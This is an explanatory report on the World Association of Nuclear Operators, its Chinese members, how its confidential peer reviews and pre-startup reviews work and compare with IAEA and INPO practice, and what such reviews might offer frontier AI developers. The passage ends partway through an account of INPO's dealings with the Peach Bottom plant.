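# Chinese nuclear operators in the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and what its peer reviews offer frontier AI developers

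## What are WANO, CNNC and CGN?

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is an association of companies that run commercial nuclear power plants. It was founded on 15 May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, and is a company limited by guarantee with a registered office in London. WANO's *Our History* puts its membership at more than 125 organisations with more than 460 reactors, covering practically every country that produces nuclear power. Its best-known activity is peer review. Experienced staff from other members visit a plant, compare what they see with shared criteria, and report in confidence to the plant's management. China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and China General Nuclear Power Group (CGN), the two largest nuclear companies in China, are members, as are American, Russian, French and Japanese operators.

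### Operators, regulators, vendors and the IAEA

An operator is the company that runs a reactor. Its staff work in the control room, plan maintenance and decide when to shut the reactor down. A vendor, such as Westinghouse in the United States or Framatome in France, designs and sells reactors. A regulator is a state agency that licenses the plant and can withhold permission to run it. China's regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, licenses each plant in stages, starting with the site, followed by construction, fuel loading and operation, according to *Nuclear Power in China*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

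WANO issues no licences. Mitchell (2019), speaking as its chairman in *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development*, said each member is ultimately accountable for safety at its own units.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, is an organisation of governments. Its inspectors have a right of entry to check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs, but they have no such right to check safety. *The International Framework For Nuclear Power*, an IAEA speech to WANO's members in Paris in the mid-1990s, explains why. Governments created weapons inspections because they could not assume that every state would see an advantage in staying without nuclear weapons. They left safety to the operators and national authorities because they assumed that every operator, and every state with a reactor, would want to avoid accidents.

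That assumption is incomplete, because an operator can sincerely want to avoid accidents and still be bad at avoiding them, or not know how far its habits have slipped behind those of other plants. The IAEA can help by sending a safety team, on what it calls an OSART mission, but only when a government asks for one. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which opened for signature in September 1994, commits states to a high level of safety but does not have the agency supervise them. Instead, states write reports and review one another's. The same speaker thought that WANO's success with peer review had helped persuade governments to adopt that method.

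### From Three Mile Island to Moscow

WANO's founders borrowed heavily from an American organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling and part of the core melted. The commission that investigated the accident recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of operation, and in December the American utilities founded INPO in Atlanta. The utilities fund INPO, and its teams evaluate every plant against common objectives and keep the results confidential. Many of WANO's programmes follow INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*.

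Chernobyl, in April 1986, had the same effect on the rest of the world's operators. Zack Pate, who ran INPO for many years and chaired WANO from 1997, gave American regulators a first-hand account of what followed (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators*, 2002). He said that a planning meeting in Paris, a little more than a year after the accident, drew top executives from 29 countries, and that virtually all of them accepted the need for an international safety organisation of their own. Pate was speaking some fifteen years later, as WANO's outgoing head, to commissioners who had just praised him, so his claims about its achievements need checking elsewhere, but there is little reason to doubt his order of events. According to the *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Walter Charles Marshall* (Mayer, Harper and Powell, 2009),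 Lord Marshall, then chairman of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, was leading the group drafting a charter by the autumn of 1988.

The operators signed that charter in Moscow, at a meeting Marshall hosted with Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic energy. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported the same day that, by the organisers' count, nearly all of the 150 authorities then running nuclear plants, from 31 countries, had come. Marshall told the opening session that the utilities should have done this years earlier, and that it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

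Most public evidence about why operators on both sides of the Cold War joined WANO comes from the operators themselves. The official reason, unchanged in four decades, is that an event at any one plant affects the entire industry, which WANO (2026) repeated for the fortieth anniversary of the Chernobyl accident. This reason concerns reputation as well as safety, and the Los Angeles report of 1989 listed a better public image among the new body's purposes. The Soviet accident had damaged the standing of every utility with a reactor, and Western utilities could do nothing about Soviet reactors without Soviet cooperation.

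The founders also helped by asking little of members. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) listed the first aims as faster exchange of information, a shared database and direct contact between the staff of different plants. Nobody had to agree to an inspection. Mitchell later confirmed in Obninsk that members had at first agreed only to share operating experience and information on events. The association also avoided questions that governments would have fought over. Marshall set up a users' group for Soviet-built reactors so that their operators could keep working together without politics as the Soviet Union broke up. When Iran joined in March 2002, Pate explained to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that WANO had no influence over whether Iran built a plant or which technology it chose, but that if a country was going to run a civilian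 reactor, WANO wanted to help it do so safely.

State ownership was no obstacle to a Chinese company joining WANO either, since state bodies had been involved from the start. The Soviet co-host was a minister, and Marshall ran a public board that the British government was only then preparing to privatise.

WANO introduced peer reviews later and gradually. A WANO team carried out the first in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. According to Pate, each region held two trial reviews over 1992 and 1993, and the plants that had volunteered then reported favourably to other members. By about 1995 the programme was established and aimed to review half the world's plants by 2000; it reached 62 percent. Reviews were still voluntary when Pate spoke in 2002, and members made them mandatory only in 2006, seventeen years after WANO was founded.

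### How WANO is organised

The members meet in a General Assembly, and a Governing Board sets policy. According to WANO's *Governance and Structure*, the board has three governors from each of four regional centres, plus the chairman, the president and the chief executive. One of each centre's seats goes automatically to the chair of the regional board and another to the head of the centre's largest member. The regional board nominates a candidate for the third. The present chairman, José Gago, spent ten years running a Spanish operator, and several Chinese executives have governance roles. The London office oversees the organisation, with a support office in Shanghai, but the regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo handle most of the contact with plants.

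Membership is voluntary. According to WANO's *Who are our members*, any owner or operator of a nuclear power plant or reprocessing facility can join, as can non-governmental organisations with an important bearing on nuclear safety. Members must affiliate with one or more regional centres and can let another member represent them. American utilities take part through INPO, which shares a building with the Atlanta centre. Pate said the founders "basically married" INPO and the centre, and WANO gave the American companies credit for the INPO evaluations they already had.

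Geography and reactor design largely determine which centre an operator belongs to. When Pate went through the list in 2002, every member of the Moscow centre ran Russian-designed plants or was building or hoping for one. Romania belonged to Atlanta because its reactor was Canadian, and Slovenia because its plant came from Westinghouse. China belonged to Tokyo as an Asian operator and to Paris because of the French technology at Daya Bay, near Hong Kong. Grouping operators by design helps because a crew that has trouble with a particular pump or control system learns most from another crew with the same one. It also has a drawback, which one of the commissioners raised with Pate. Good management does not depend on the make of the reactor, and plants of one type can share the same bad habits. Pate answered that review teams nearly always mix regions. At the Loviisa plant in Finland, which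 has Russian-designed reactors, about nine of the sixteen or so reviewers came from the Moscow centre and the others from Western Europe, North America and Asia.

Besides peer review, WANO runs three kinds of service, under names that it has changed over the years.

Performance analysis means collecting and sharing information about what happens at plants. Members report events to WANO, which circulates them as operating experience reports so that other plants can prevent a repeat. Members also report figures on each reactor, including available capacity, output lost to unplanned stoppages, workers' radiation dose and their accident rate. WANO uses a weighted formula to combine these into a score out of 100, the WANO index, which is separate from any peer review. The number of reactors in the index rose from 373 in 1990 to 428 in 2001. The plants supply the data themselves. Pate told the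 commissioners that comparisons between plants and occasional checks during reviews had found errors but nothing that looked deliberate. Outsiders have no way to test that claim.

Member support is help with a specific problem. In World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, Mitchell gave the example of a plant about to replace its steam generators. It can ask its regional centre for the name of someone who has already done this and find out what went wrong. New plants get more help, with about 45 assistance activities a year for reactors not yet in service by Mitchell's count in 2019. Every new unit also has a pre-startup peer review before it first sustains a chain reaction.

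WANO's training consists of workshops and seminars for people such as plant managers, maintenance chiefs and radiation protection staff. As of 2002, WANO did not accredit its members' training programmes, whereas INPO accredits those of American plants.

### The Chinese operators

China had no power reactor in service when the operators met in Moscow. In April 2026 the China Nuclear Energy Association (CNEA), the industry's own association, counted 60 commercial reactors running, 36 under construction and 16 more approved. Chinese state media reported the count in English, as did *China's installed nuclear power capacity hits 125M KW, ranks first globally* (2026), an item from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The 125 gigawatts in that title almost certainly include plants that have not been built yet. The World Nuclear Association puts running capacity at the end of 2025 at about 62 gigawatts,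 with another 43 under construction, and sixteen large reactors would supply roughly the remaining 20. CNEA expected seven units to start up during 2026, so the number running has probably risen since April. Even at 60, China has about one in eight of the reactors in WANO, and over half of those under construction worldwide.

The state controls all the main operators. CNNC runs its reactors through a subsidiary, China National Nuclear Power (CNNP). CGN's plants include Daya Bay and Taishan, both in Guangdong province. State Power Investment Corporation (SPIC) is the third operator, and China Huaneng Group, a large electricity generator, has a smaller nuclear business. Daya Bay also has an outside investor, the Hong Kong utility CLP, which owns a quarter of the plant. About 80 percent of the plant's output goes to Hong Kong.

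The companies have a common owner but have competed over reactor designs. CNNC and a forerunner of SPIC's nuclear arm fought over whether to build Chinese or imported designs, and the side favouring imports won in about 2004. CNNC and CGN later developed separate reactors of the same size until the government ordered them to consolidate the designs. This led to the Hualong One, now China's main export model.

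Growth this fast strains a regulator. In January 2011, a research office of China's cabinet warned that the nuclear safety administration had only 1,000 staff and would need more than four times as many by 2020. An IAEA team that reviewed the Chinese system in July 2025 found significant progress but said staffing had to keep pace with the industry.

The fleet consists of imported reactors and Chinese designs based on them. The first imports were French reactors for Daya Bay, bought in a 1980s deal. CGN developed them into the CPR-1000, which it built in large numbers. Taishan has two EPRs, a later French design. Russia supplied reactors for Tianwan, on the coast north of Shanghai, and Canada supplied two heavy-water reactors for Qinshan, south of Shanghai. Four American AP1000s, designed by Westinghouse, entered service in 2018, two at CNNC's Sanmen plant and two at Haiyang, which now belongs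 to SPIC. Chinese engineers have since produced local versions of the AP1000.

By the logic of WANO's regional centres, a Chinese engineer's closest colleagues may work in France, Russia, Canada or the United States, depending on the plant. The only AP1000s operating outside China are in the United States. This makes exchange with American operators valuable, but relations between the two governments make it awkward. The exchange may also fade as China builds more Hualong One reactors, because more of the relevant experience will be Chinese.

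So companies from states that distrust one another have agreed to let each other's engineers into plants where a serious mistake could contaminate a region. The question is whether rivals can really inspect one another's most dangerous work this way, whether the inspections change anything, and whether frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could do the same. These developers include American and Chinese firms, and they would start from a harder position in at least one respect. A French utility and a Chinese one rarely sell electricity to the same customer, while AI developers compete for the same users with products whose inner workings are the main thing they have to protect.

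## How does a WANO peer review work?

A standard peer review covers all the operating reactors at one plant. Since the Fukushima accident of 2011, WANO has moved towards reviewing every plant every four years, with a follow-up visit halfway between reviews, according to WANO's *Peer Review*. Its earlier goal, according to the IAEA, was at least one review every six years.

WANO does not publish its reports, so public knowledge of the procedure comes from people who have taken part and from a few guidelines. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporozhie plant, wrote the fullest account. He joined his first review team in 2013 and described the process in *Nuclear Engineering International* a year later. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) gives an outside view. It was part of a European project on learning in organisations,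 but still relied on WANO's documents and on talks with its staff in Paris.

### The criteria

Reviewers compare the plant against a document called the Performance Objectives and Criteria. Each objective describes one aspect of a well-run plant, and the criteria under it spell out what that usually involves. A plant can miss some of the criteria and still meet the objective, according to WANO (2023). Kovynev thought the document read like a description of an ideal nuclear station.

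Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, explained in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that its review teams measure how far a plant is from the industry's best practice, not whether it complies with national regulations. Checking compliance is the job of a regulator's inspectors, so a plant can satisfy its regulator completely and still get a list of findings from WANO.

The criteria cover the plant's main departments: operations, maintenance, chemistry, engineering, radiological protection and training. They also cover matters that involve several departments, such as how the plant schedules work, keeps equipment reliable, fights fires and learns from events elsewhere. On that last point, the team checks what the plant has done about the recommendations in WANO's most important operating experience reports.

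According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), WANO does not evaluate a reactor's design or recommend changes to it, although since Fukushima its teams have looked at whether a plant properly manages the design features its safety depends on. For example, a team could criticise the upkeep of the emergency generators, but would not say whether the plant was designed with enough of them.

WANO revises the criteria every few years. According to NS Energy, the version that took effect in January 2014 added lessons from Fukushima and a part on basic behaviour, such as an organisation's tolerance of risk. That part applied to everyone from the board of directors to the mechanics. The next version came into full use in July 2020, and WANO's *Key initiatives for 2020* described it as suitable for all technologies and cultures.

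That is a large claim, and Wahlström and colleagues had doubts about an earlier version of it. They considered the lack of firm norms perhaps the biggest methodological problem in the process. The criteria leave a lot to judgement, so reviewers rely on their own unspoken ideas of good work. An experienced maintenance chief may therefore notice something that no checklist would mention, but a reviewer may also object to a practice only because people at home do it differently. The researchers had heard anecdotes of such clashes, and found that WANO already used its training to warn reviewers about cultural bias.

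### The team and its preparation

Kovynev said a team has a leader and up to 25 reviewers, while Engkvist said 15 or 20 people. Actual teams vary more. Rosatom Newsletter's *WANO Peer Review Started at Kursk NPP* reported 27 experts from ten countries at that Russian plant, and Nuclear Engineering International reported only 12 at Novovoronezh, also in Russia, in August 2021. Both teams stayed for two weeks.

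According to Kovynev, a team leader must have run a plant or held a comparable post, and have worked in the industry for at least a decade. Reviewers need five years in the industry and a post such as department head or shift manager. Whenever possible, the team includes someone from each of WANO's four regional centres. Reviewers are lent by their employers, and when Wahlström and colleagues wrote, they were paid only their direct costs. All reviewers come from nuclear plants or WANO's staff. Wahlström and colleagues suggested occasionally adding a safety manager from an airline, a chemical company or a hospital, since people from the same industry may share blind spots.

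WANO trains every reviewer to observe work and conduct interviews. A written guide divides each area into questions for them to answer. In 2003 a team spent a week on training and getting to know the plant before the review itself began.

About six months before the review, according to Kovynev, the plant sends the team its organisation charts, procedures, test schedules, performance figures, analyses of past events and an assessment of its own weaknesses. The team leader and a few others also make a preliminary visit. The documents and the visit give the full team some idea of where to look when it arrives.

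### On site

A review takes at least ten long working days at the plant. The reviewers first tour the plant in small groups. They then usually work in pairs on an area, but often separate to cover more ground. They divide their time between watching work, interviewing staff and reading documents.

Observation is the most important part of a review, because procedures only show how people are supposed to do a job. Reviewers want to see how they do it when it's late and the right tool is missing. WANO's *Independent Oversight* (2018), a guideline issued with the IAEA for companies' own safety overseers, advises observers to follow a job from the briefing onwards and stay until the workers get used to being watched and behave normally. It also warns that skipped steps are harder to notice than badly done ones. This advice applies equally to visiting teams.

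Reviewers also watch control-room crews in the plant's simulator, a replica control room driven by a computer model of the reactor. A real emergency is very unlikely during a two-week visit, so the team uses the simulator to see how a crew would respond to one, including whether its members talk to each other clearly and whether the shift manager keeps track of the overall situation.

Each reviewer has a counterpart, a plant employee responsible for the same area, who answers questions, finds people and documents, and checks facts. The reviewers go over what they have written with plant staff every day, so that a mistranslation or a misunderstood valve label does not become a finding. Kovynev called language a serious obstacle, even with good interpreters.

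The team also holds its own meeting every day. When a reviewer brings up an observation, the others ask "so what?", and the reviewer has to explain how it could affect safety. Notes must record facts, not opinions, and must not criticise individuals. The leader softens blunt wording. The reviewers are tactful because they depend on people who, as Kovynev pointed out, do not enjoy having their performance reviewed. He said the reviewers' rule is to be partners, not inspectors.

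### From observations to a finding

By the second week the team has a large pile of observations, most of them minor. It sorts them under a smaller number of headings and looks for patterns. The 2018 WANO guideline for companies' own overseers describes a simple way to do this, which is to write each fact on a sticky note, put the notes on a wall chart and move them around until groups form. One or two notes in a group are too few to support a conclusion, but four to six good examples are usually enough. The team should write down what the problem is only after analysing the causes.

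Each finding in a WANO peer review is either a strength or an area for improvement. An area for improvement is a gap between the plant's practice and excellence that harms or could harm safety or reliability. For each one, the reviewers give the supporting facts, possible consequences and likely causes.

An invented example shows the steps. A reviewer watches two mechanics working on an open pump in the emergency cooling system. Their log lists 14 tools, but 16 are lying beside the pump. On another day, a second reviewer sees a pipe in a different building with its open end uncovered. A third reads old event reports and finds that the plant discovered a bolt or a piece of wire inside its systems three times in the past year. Each time, it reminded staff of the rules and closed the case. In an interview, a contractor mentions that no supervisor has visited his job since the reactor shut down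 for maintenance.

- **Checking the facts.** The counterpart shows that the open pipe is no longer connected to anything and is due for removal. The team drops it. The tool count stands, and on two later jobs the reviewers find logs that don't match either.
- **So what?** A forgotten tool or bolt can travel with the water, jam a pump or damage the fuel.
- **Looking for the cause.** The obvious explanation is careless mechanics. But the logs are wrong on several jobs with different crews, so the reviewers keep asking why. They learn that supervisors spend maintenance shutdowns in an office approving paperwork, and that nobody compared the three earlier events with one another.
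- **The finding.** "Maintenance crews do not reliably control tools and parts around open safety equipment. Supervisors are seldom present to correct them, and the plant has treated repeated events as separate mistakes."
- **The correction.** The plant moves the paperwork to other staff and requires supervisors to visit every job on open safety equipment. During the next shutdown it makes unannounced checks and counts the tools that do not match the logs.

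The last step matters because a plant can easily act on a finding without solving the problem. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline by a working group of operators with new reactors, recommends writing each response in four parts: the gap, the reason it exists, an action that addresses that reason, and a measure of whether the action worked. In the invented finding, more training would leave the supervisors in their office, even though it would look like a sensible response.

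### The exit meeting and the follow-up

Towards the end of the review, the team goes through its findings with senior plant managers to get their agreement on the facts and make sure they understand the conclusions. The team leader then finishes the written report, which in 2003 took three to five weeks after the visit, and presents it at an exit meeting. The company's chief executive attends this meeting so that the team can get a commitment from the person who controls the money and staff.

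Staff at the regional centre who were not on the review team then check the findings for quality and look for problems that other plants share. The plant remains responsible for fixing its problems and draws up the corrective actions. It can ask for help, and the centre may send specialists on a support mission or invite the plant's staff to a workshop.

About two years later, a smaller team, often including some of the original reviewers, returns for a shorter visit. It looks only at the areas that needed improvement and judges whether the plant's actions worked. The team that ran a pilot review at Ukraine's Rovno plant, for example, identified seven areas for improvement and planned to return in two years (World Nuclear News' *Ukraine applauds WANO's pilot cross-centre review at Rovno*).

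WANO peer reviews are better at finding problems than at getting them fixed. Wahlström and colleagues reported in 2003 that the same observations kept recurring, and WANO's staff confirmed this but had no clear view of the best remedy. The researchers offered three explanations: findings may be too abstract to connect with anyone's daily work, they may reflect dilemmas that have no good solution, or staff may be too busy running the plant. WANO has changed a lot since then, but these explanations aren't specific to that time.

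### Before a new reactor starts

The pre-startup review comes before first criticality, the start of the chain reaction. Until then, the fuel is only slightly radioactive and workers can reach most of the equipment. Afterwards, the fuel becomes intensely radioactive and keeps producing heat even when the reactor is off. If someone notices before startup that the crew is not ready, the company faces a delay, but the consequences may be much worse if nobody notices.

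After years of construction, when finishing on schedule came first, the organisation also has to become an operator that stops when something looks wrong. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, WANO found that it needed to help new plants make this change earlier than it used to, well before the pre-startup review.

The review normally takes place after the hot functional tests, in which the plant runs its systems at working temperature and pressure with no nuclear fuel inside, and before fuel loading. The 2025 WANO guideline gives the timing as one to two months before fuel loading in one passage and two to four months in another. The company's chief executive must request the review 18 to 24 months ahead.

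A pre-startup team uses its own version of the criteria and concentrates on safety systems, paying little attention to the turbine side of the plant. Many procedures aren't yet in use, so the team often has to judge plans where an ordinary team would watch work. It also sorts its findings by urgency. A finding is "safety-significant" if failing to resolve it before loading fuel or starting the reactor would threaten nuclear safety. Typical examples concern control-room crew performance, control of the chain reaction, fire protection and safety systems that are not ready.

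Under the guideline, the plant should resolve such findings before start-up, regardless of the schedule. WANO cannot block the start-up, but it can send the team back or extend the visit, and it may repeat the review if the start-up is interrupted for more than a year. An ordinary peer review follows two years after the reactor joins the grid.

WANO conducted its first pre-startup reviews at Khmelnitski and Rovno in Ukraine (WANO, 2019). In September 2012 it opened an office for these reviews in Hong Kong, because it expected most new reactors to start up in that region.

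The working group behind the 2025 guideline also surveyed people about how these reviews and the equivalent IAEA missions had gone. It received 29 responses, 21 from new plants and the rest from team leaders. CNNC, CGN and China Huaneng were among the companies that answered. Respondents complained that plants had assessed themselves too kindly and that reviewers found problems the staff should have found. They also reported that some reviews took place so early that the teams had to repeat them, and that export controls and company secrecy sometimes kept documents from the reviewers during preparation. A sample this small is weak evidence of how common these problems are, and the summary does not attribute answers to companies. However, the criticisms come from people inside the system, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

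### Headquarters and the overall grade

A head office can contribute to an accident by cutting the maintenance budget, leaving posts empty or appointing a manager who discourages staff from reporting problems. WANO therefore also conducts corporate peer reviews, which examine how decisions at a member's headquarters affect nuclear safety across the company. These reviews came out of the reforms after Fukushima. Nuclear Plant Journal reported that they take place every six years.

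The same article described a confidential numerical rating that WANO gives each plant after a peer review. This is probably the "WANO assessment" in WANO's list of post-Fukushima projects. Unlike the WANO index, the rating sums up the judgement of reviewers who have seen the plant. When a company boasts of a high WANO score, it nearly always means the index, since the rating is confidential.

### Who can read the report

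The company that hosts the review and WANO's regional centre get the full report. Kovynev wrote in 2014 that nobody else received it. WANO gives third parties no information about its reviews, and team members are not expected to talk to the media.

The public documents are less clear about what other members can read. Members do receive the strengths and good practices that teams collect, as WANO tells prospective members. The regional centres also look for weaknesses that several plants share and include them in an annual report on the reviews. But according to the 2025 WANO guideline, the members' website contains the results of ordinary peer reviews and some results of pre-startup reviews. The documents do not show whether WANO has started sharing more since Kovynev wrote, or whether the website holds only findings, without the full reports or the names of the plants.

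WANO does not send the report to the regulator, but the operator may be able to share it. The guideline says that the results of a pre-startup review could give a regulator confidence if the host shares them within the rules of its membership, but it does not set out those rules. Practice may therefore differ between countries, and a regulator's knowledge of a review depends on what the operator chooses to share or must share under national law.

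Reviewers can leave their raw notes with the host plant as a guide to smaller problems. Under the guideline, the plant should control who gets the notes, keep the people in them anonymous and not use them to discipline anyone.

In June 2012 Vladimir Asmolov, then WANO's president, called for it to publish its peer reviews. Jacques Regaldo, the chairman, said this would not happen soon, because people speak differently when they know their words will be public (NS Energy). Engkvist later gave a similar reason for confidentiality, and added that plants would otherwise face interference from regulators. Another WANO representative argued in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* that confidentiality lets review teams be far more frank with weaker plants.

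The people making this argument are all insiders, and confidentiality also spares their members embarrassment. The argument is still a good one, and Wahlström and colleagues, who had no plants to protect, accepted it. But confidentiality means the public has to take the quality of the reviews on trust. Outsiders cannot test it by comparing confidential and published reviews of the same plant, because they cannot see the confidential ones.

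### From one large visit to continuous contact

In the four years between reviews, managers can leave and repairs can pile up, so a review team may discover a decline that began years earlier. Engkvist said that even with a follow-up after two years, WANO was not seeing plants often enough to know whether their action plans worked. Members asked for something better, and according to NucNet's *CEO Outlines Vision As Association Moves To Address Specific Gaps In Excellence* (2022), they also had commercial reasons, such as running old plants for longer and preparing for new ones.

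The result was a programme called Action for Excellence. WANO piloted it at the Tokyo centre under Naoki Chigusa, who later succeeded Engkvist as chief executive (World Nuclear News' *WANO prepares for growth of new nuclear*). Its main tool is enhanced performance monitoring. Every quarter, WANO collects data from each reactor on about 60 indicators in seven areas, including operations, maintenance and engineering. Many are early signs of trouble, such as a growing backlog of repairs, that may appear long before anything breaks. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* reported that WANO chose the indicators by analysing more than 1,000 past peer reviews, partly with machine learning, to find signs that had come before serious problems.

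According to WANO's *Overview of Services*, staff discuss each plant's results in a collegial review meeting, where they check that they have identified the gaps correctly and decide how much attention the plant needs. They then present their conclusions to the plant's executives in a second meeting. A plant that is doing well gets little more than regular feedback. One that has struggled with the same problem for a long time may get what Engkvist called recovery, in which WANO searches the whole membership for someone who has dealt with that problem, successfully or not.

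José Gago, the incoming chairman, said in March 2025 that WANO would keep the large visit, a full assessment of every plant every four years, because there was no other way to do it (Dalton (2025), in *Global Nuclear Safety Group WANO Rolls Out New Service*). He is probably right. The plants supply the quarterly figures themselves, and a plant with poor habits may also be poor at recording them. A maintenance backlog can shrink because the mechanics have caught up or because someone has reclassified the jobs, and it takes a person on site to tell which. At present, only WANO can check whether the indicators predict trouble, because it alone holds the data and the old reviews.

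### How an OSART mission differs

To plant staff, the IAEA's OSART missions look much like WANO peer reviews. In both, a team of experienced people from several countries spends about three weeks at the plant, watches work, interviews staff and writes up what could be better. The two differ in which organization is responsible for the team and what happens to the results.

| | WANO peer review | OSART mission |
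|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | The operator, as an obligation of membership | The government |
| Who sends the team | A WANO regional centre | The IAEA |
| Standards | WANO's Performance Objectives and Criteria | The IAEA's safety standards |
| Name for a gap | Area for improvement | Recommendation or suggestion |
| Who learns the results | The operator and WANO, with some sharing among members | The operator, the regulator and the government, with partial publication |

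Ukraine's Rovno plant has had both an IAEA review and a WANO review. The IAEA sent an OSART team to review two of its reactors in 2006 at the government's request. WANO's later review did not require a government request.

The IAEA publishes only part of what its OSART missions find, although the WANO representative who defended confidentiality said that it has to publicise the findings. It issues summaries such as *OSART Mission Highlights 2016–2018*, which bring together the most significant observations from several missions. It also has a database of results since 1991, limited to missions whose reports are no longer restricted, and shares it on request with people in the nuclear industry. This is still much more than WANO releases. Wahlström and colleagues thought that the prospect of publication made OSART reports "quite diplomatic", and that a confidential report could be more open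 and so teach the plant more.

A country can use both WANO and IAEA reviews to make up for the weaknesses of each, since the IAEA's version gives the government and its regulator their own assessment. The two bodies also try not to ask a plant the same questions twice. When an IAEA OSART team has already visited a new reactor before start-up, WANO's regional centre may narrow its own pre-startup review if it is allowed to read the IAEA's report.

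## What makes operators act on a confidential review?

Fixing a problem found in a review costs money. A plant may have to stop generating power to clear a long list of overdue repairs, and one that wants its supervisors out among the maintenance crews has to pay someone else to do their paperwork. Neither WANO nor INPO, the American body whose methods WANO's founders borrowed, can fine an operator that puts off this work or close its reactors.

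INPO and WANO run similar reviews, but INPO has more power over its members, a difference people often overlook. An American operator that ignores INPO may get into trouble with its insurer, its regulator and its own board, while an operator elsewhere that ignores WANO mainly risks embarrassment. Much of the reputation of nuclear peer review comes from the United States, so anyone who wants to copy it needs to know which parts exist only there.

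### One accident harms every company

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book about INPO, gives the best-known explanation of why companies accept this kind of scrutiny. After Three Mile Island, politicians and the public blamed the whole industry as well as the company that had the accident. Another accident might have put every operator out of business. A well-run utility's future therefore depended on how the worst-run utility operated its reactors, which gave the good operators a selfish reason to interfere with the bad ones.

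INPO explains its own existence in the same way. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), written for the treaty under which states review one another's nuclear safety, attributes members' support for INPO to their recognition that each utility's actions affect all the others.

The 2011 Fukushima accident is good evidence for this argument. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant, but other Japanese companies lost the use of their reactors too. *Post Fukushima WANO*, a 2012 presentation by WANO's managing director, Felgate, listed 48 Japanese units as shut down, and most of those belonged to companies other than TEPCO. But it also listed the industry's rapid growth "despite Fukushima", with aggressive programmes to build new reactors. An accident can stop a whole country's plants while companies abroad carry on building, so operators depend much more on the safety of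 others in their own country than on the safety of those abroad.

A shared danger does not automatically make companies act safely. A company that postpones an expensive repair keeps all the savings, but every company would suffer from a resulting accident. Its managers may also believe that they won't have one. The other companies need a way to find out who is endangering them and to make that company's chief executive fix the problem. The companies also share a less admirable interest in keeping bad news about any of them from the public.

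### How INPO puts pressure on a company

INPO began grading plants in 1983. For that year's workshop of chief executives, it prepared a set of indicators for each plant, including a judgement of its overall performance. INPO's board then approved the practice of making an assessment after every evaluation, and staff would give it privately to the chief executive at the exit meeting. The assessment later became a number. In 2007 the scale ran from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose margin of safety was substantially reduced. By then no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade, and later descriptions of the scale stop at 4.

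A chief executive can explain away a list of findings more easily than the worst grade among their peers. Rees described the annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives one another's grades, from the best plants to the worst. This kind of pressure works best on a small group who know each other and expect to keep meeting.

Those same executives also govern INPO. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO vice-president, says its board consists of utility chief executives who expect INPO to be demanding of their performance. Having inspectors answer to the people they inspect would normally be a bad sign. INPO's advisory council is made up mainly of outsiders, but it can only advise. The arrangement probably depends on most board members running good plants and worrying about the other plants.

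INPO's members also have a financial stake in one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers. If one member wrecks a plant, the others help pay for it, even if nobody is hurt. The members have instructed INPO to let NEIL read its evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for anything that could affect whether it can insure a plant.

Insurance can make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argued that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the point is standard in insurance economics. INPO's reports help NEIL's efforts to prevent losses by showing how well management runs the plant.

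The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs all this with its power to license American reactors and shut them down. INPO keeps its dealings with each company private, but it encourages plants to let the NRC read their evaluations on site. If INPO finds a defect that the company is legally required to report, it tells the company first and then must make sure the NRC hears about it. The NRC also relies on an accrediting board convened by INPO to check plants' training programmes. Place called accreditation the only part of INPO's work directly tied to NRC regulation.

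If a member still does not respond, INPO's chief executive speaks to the company's chief executive, then if necessary to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. Suspension would make it harder for the company to get insurance. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend anyone. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 with a part by INPO, describes the same steps. The effect of an unused punishment is hard to judge, since companies may give in because they fear it, or INPO may be unwilling to go that far.

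Since 2014, INPO staff have also followed each plant's figures continuously, so that they can detect decline before the next evaluation. Each person is responsible for about six plants. INPO may assign a plant in steep decline to a special recovery team, which spends more time watching work on site and talking to managers.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented case of INPO confronting a failing member is Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. On 11 January 1988 Zack Pate, then INPO's president, sent a history of the case to a committee of the company's board. His letter is public because Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC. Pate had an obvious interest in showing that INPO had given plenty of warning, but his chronology is detailed, and Austin accepted its main point.

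In December 1984 an INPO team found clear signs of decline and told the chief executive and chief operating officer about weak supervision and low standards. INPO returned a year later, earlier than normal, and gave the plant a 5. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986 another INPO team checked on progress, and Pate met the two executives privately. He complained about an error with the control rods, which slow or stop the chain reaction, and about the operators' lack of training on similar errors at other plants.

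The regulator, the NRC, was also pressing the company. In June 1986 it proposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of mistakes by licensed operators, and in November its chairman met privately with the company's chief executive. INPO's next evaluation, in October, found improvement in some areas and raised the grade to 4.

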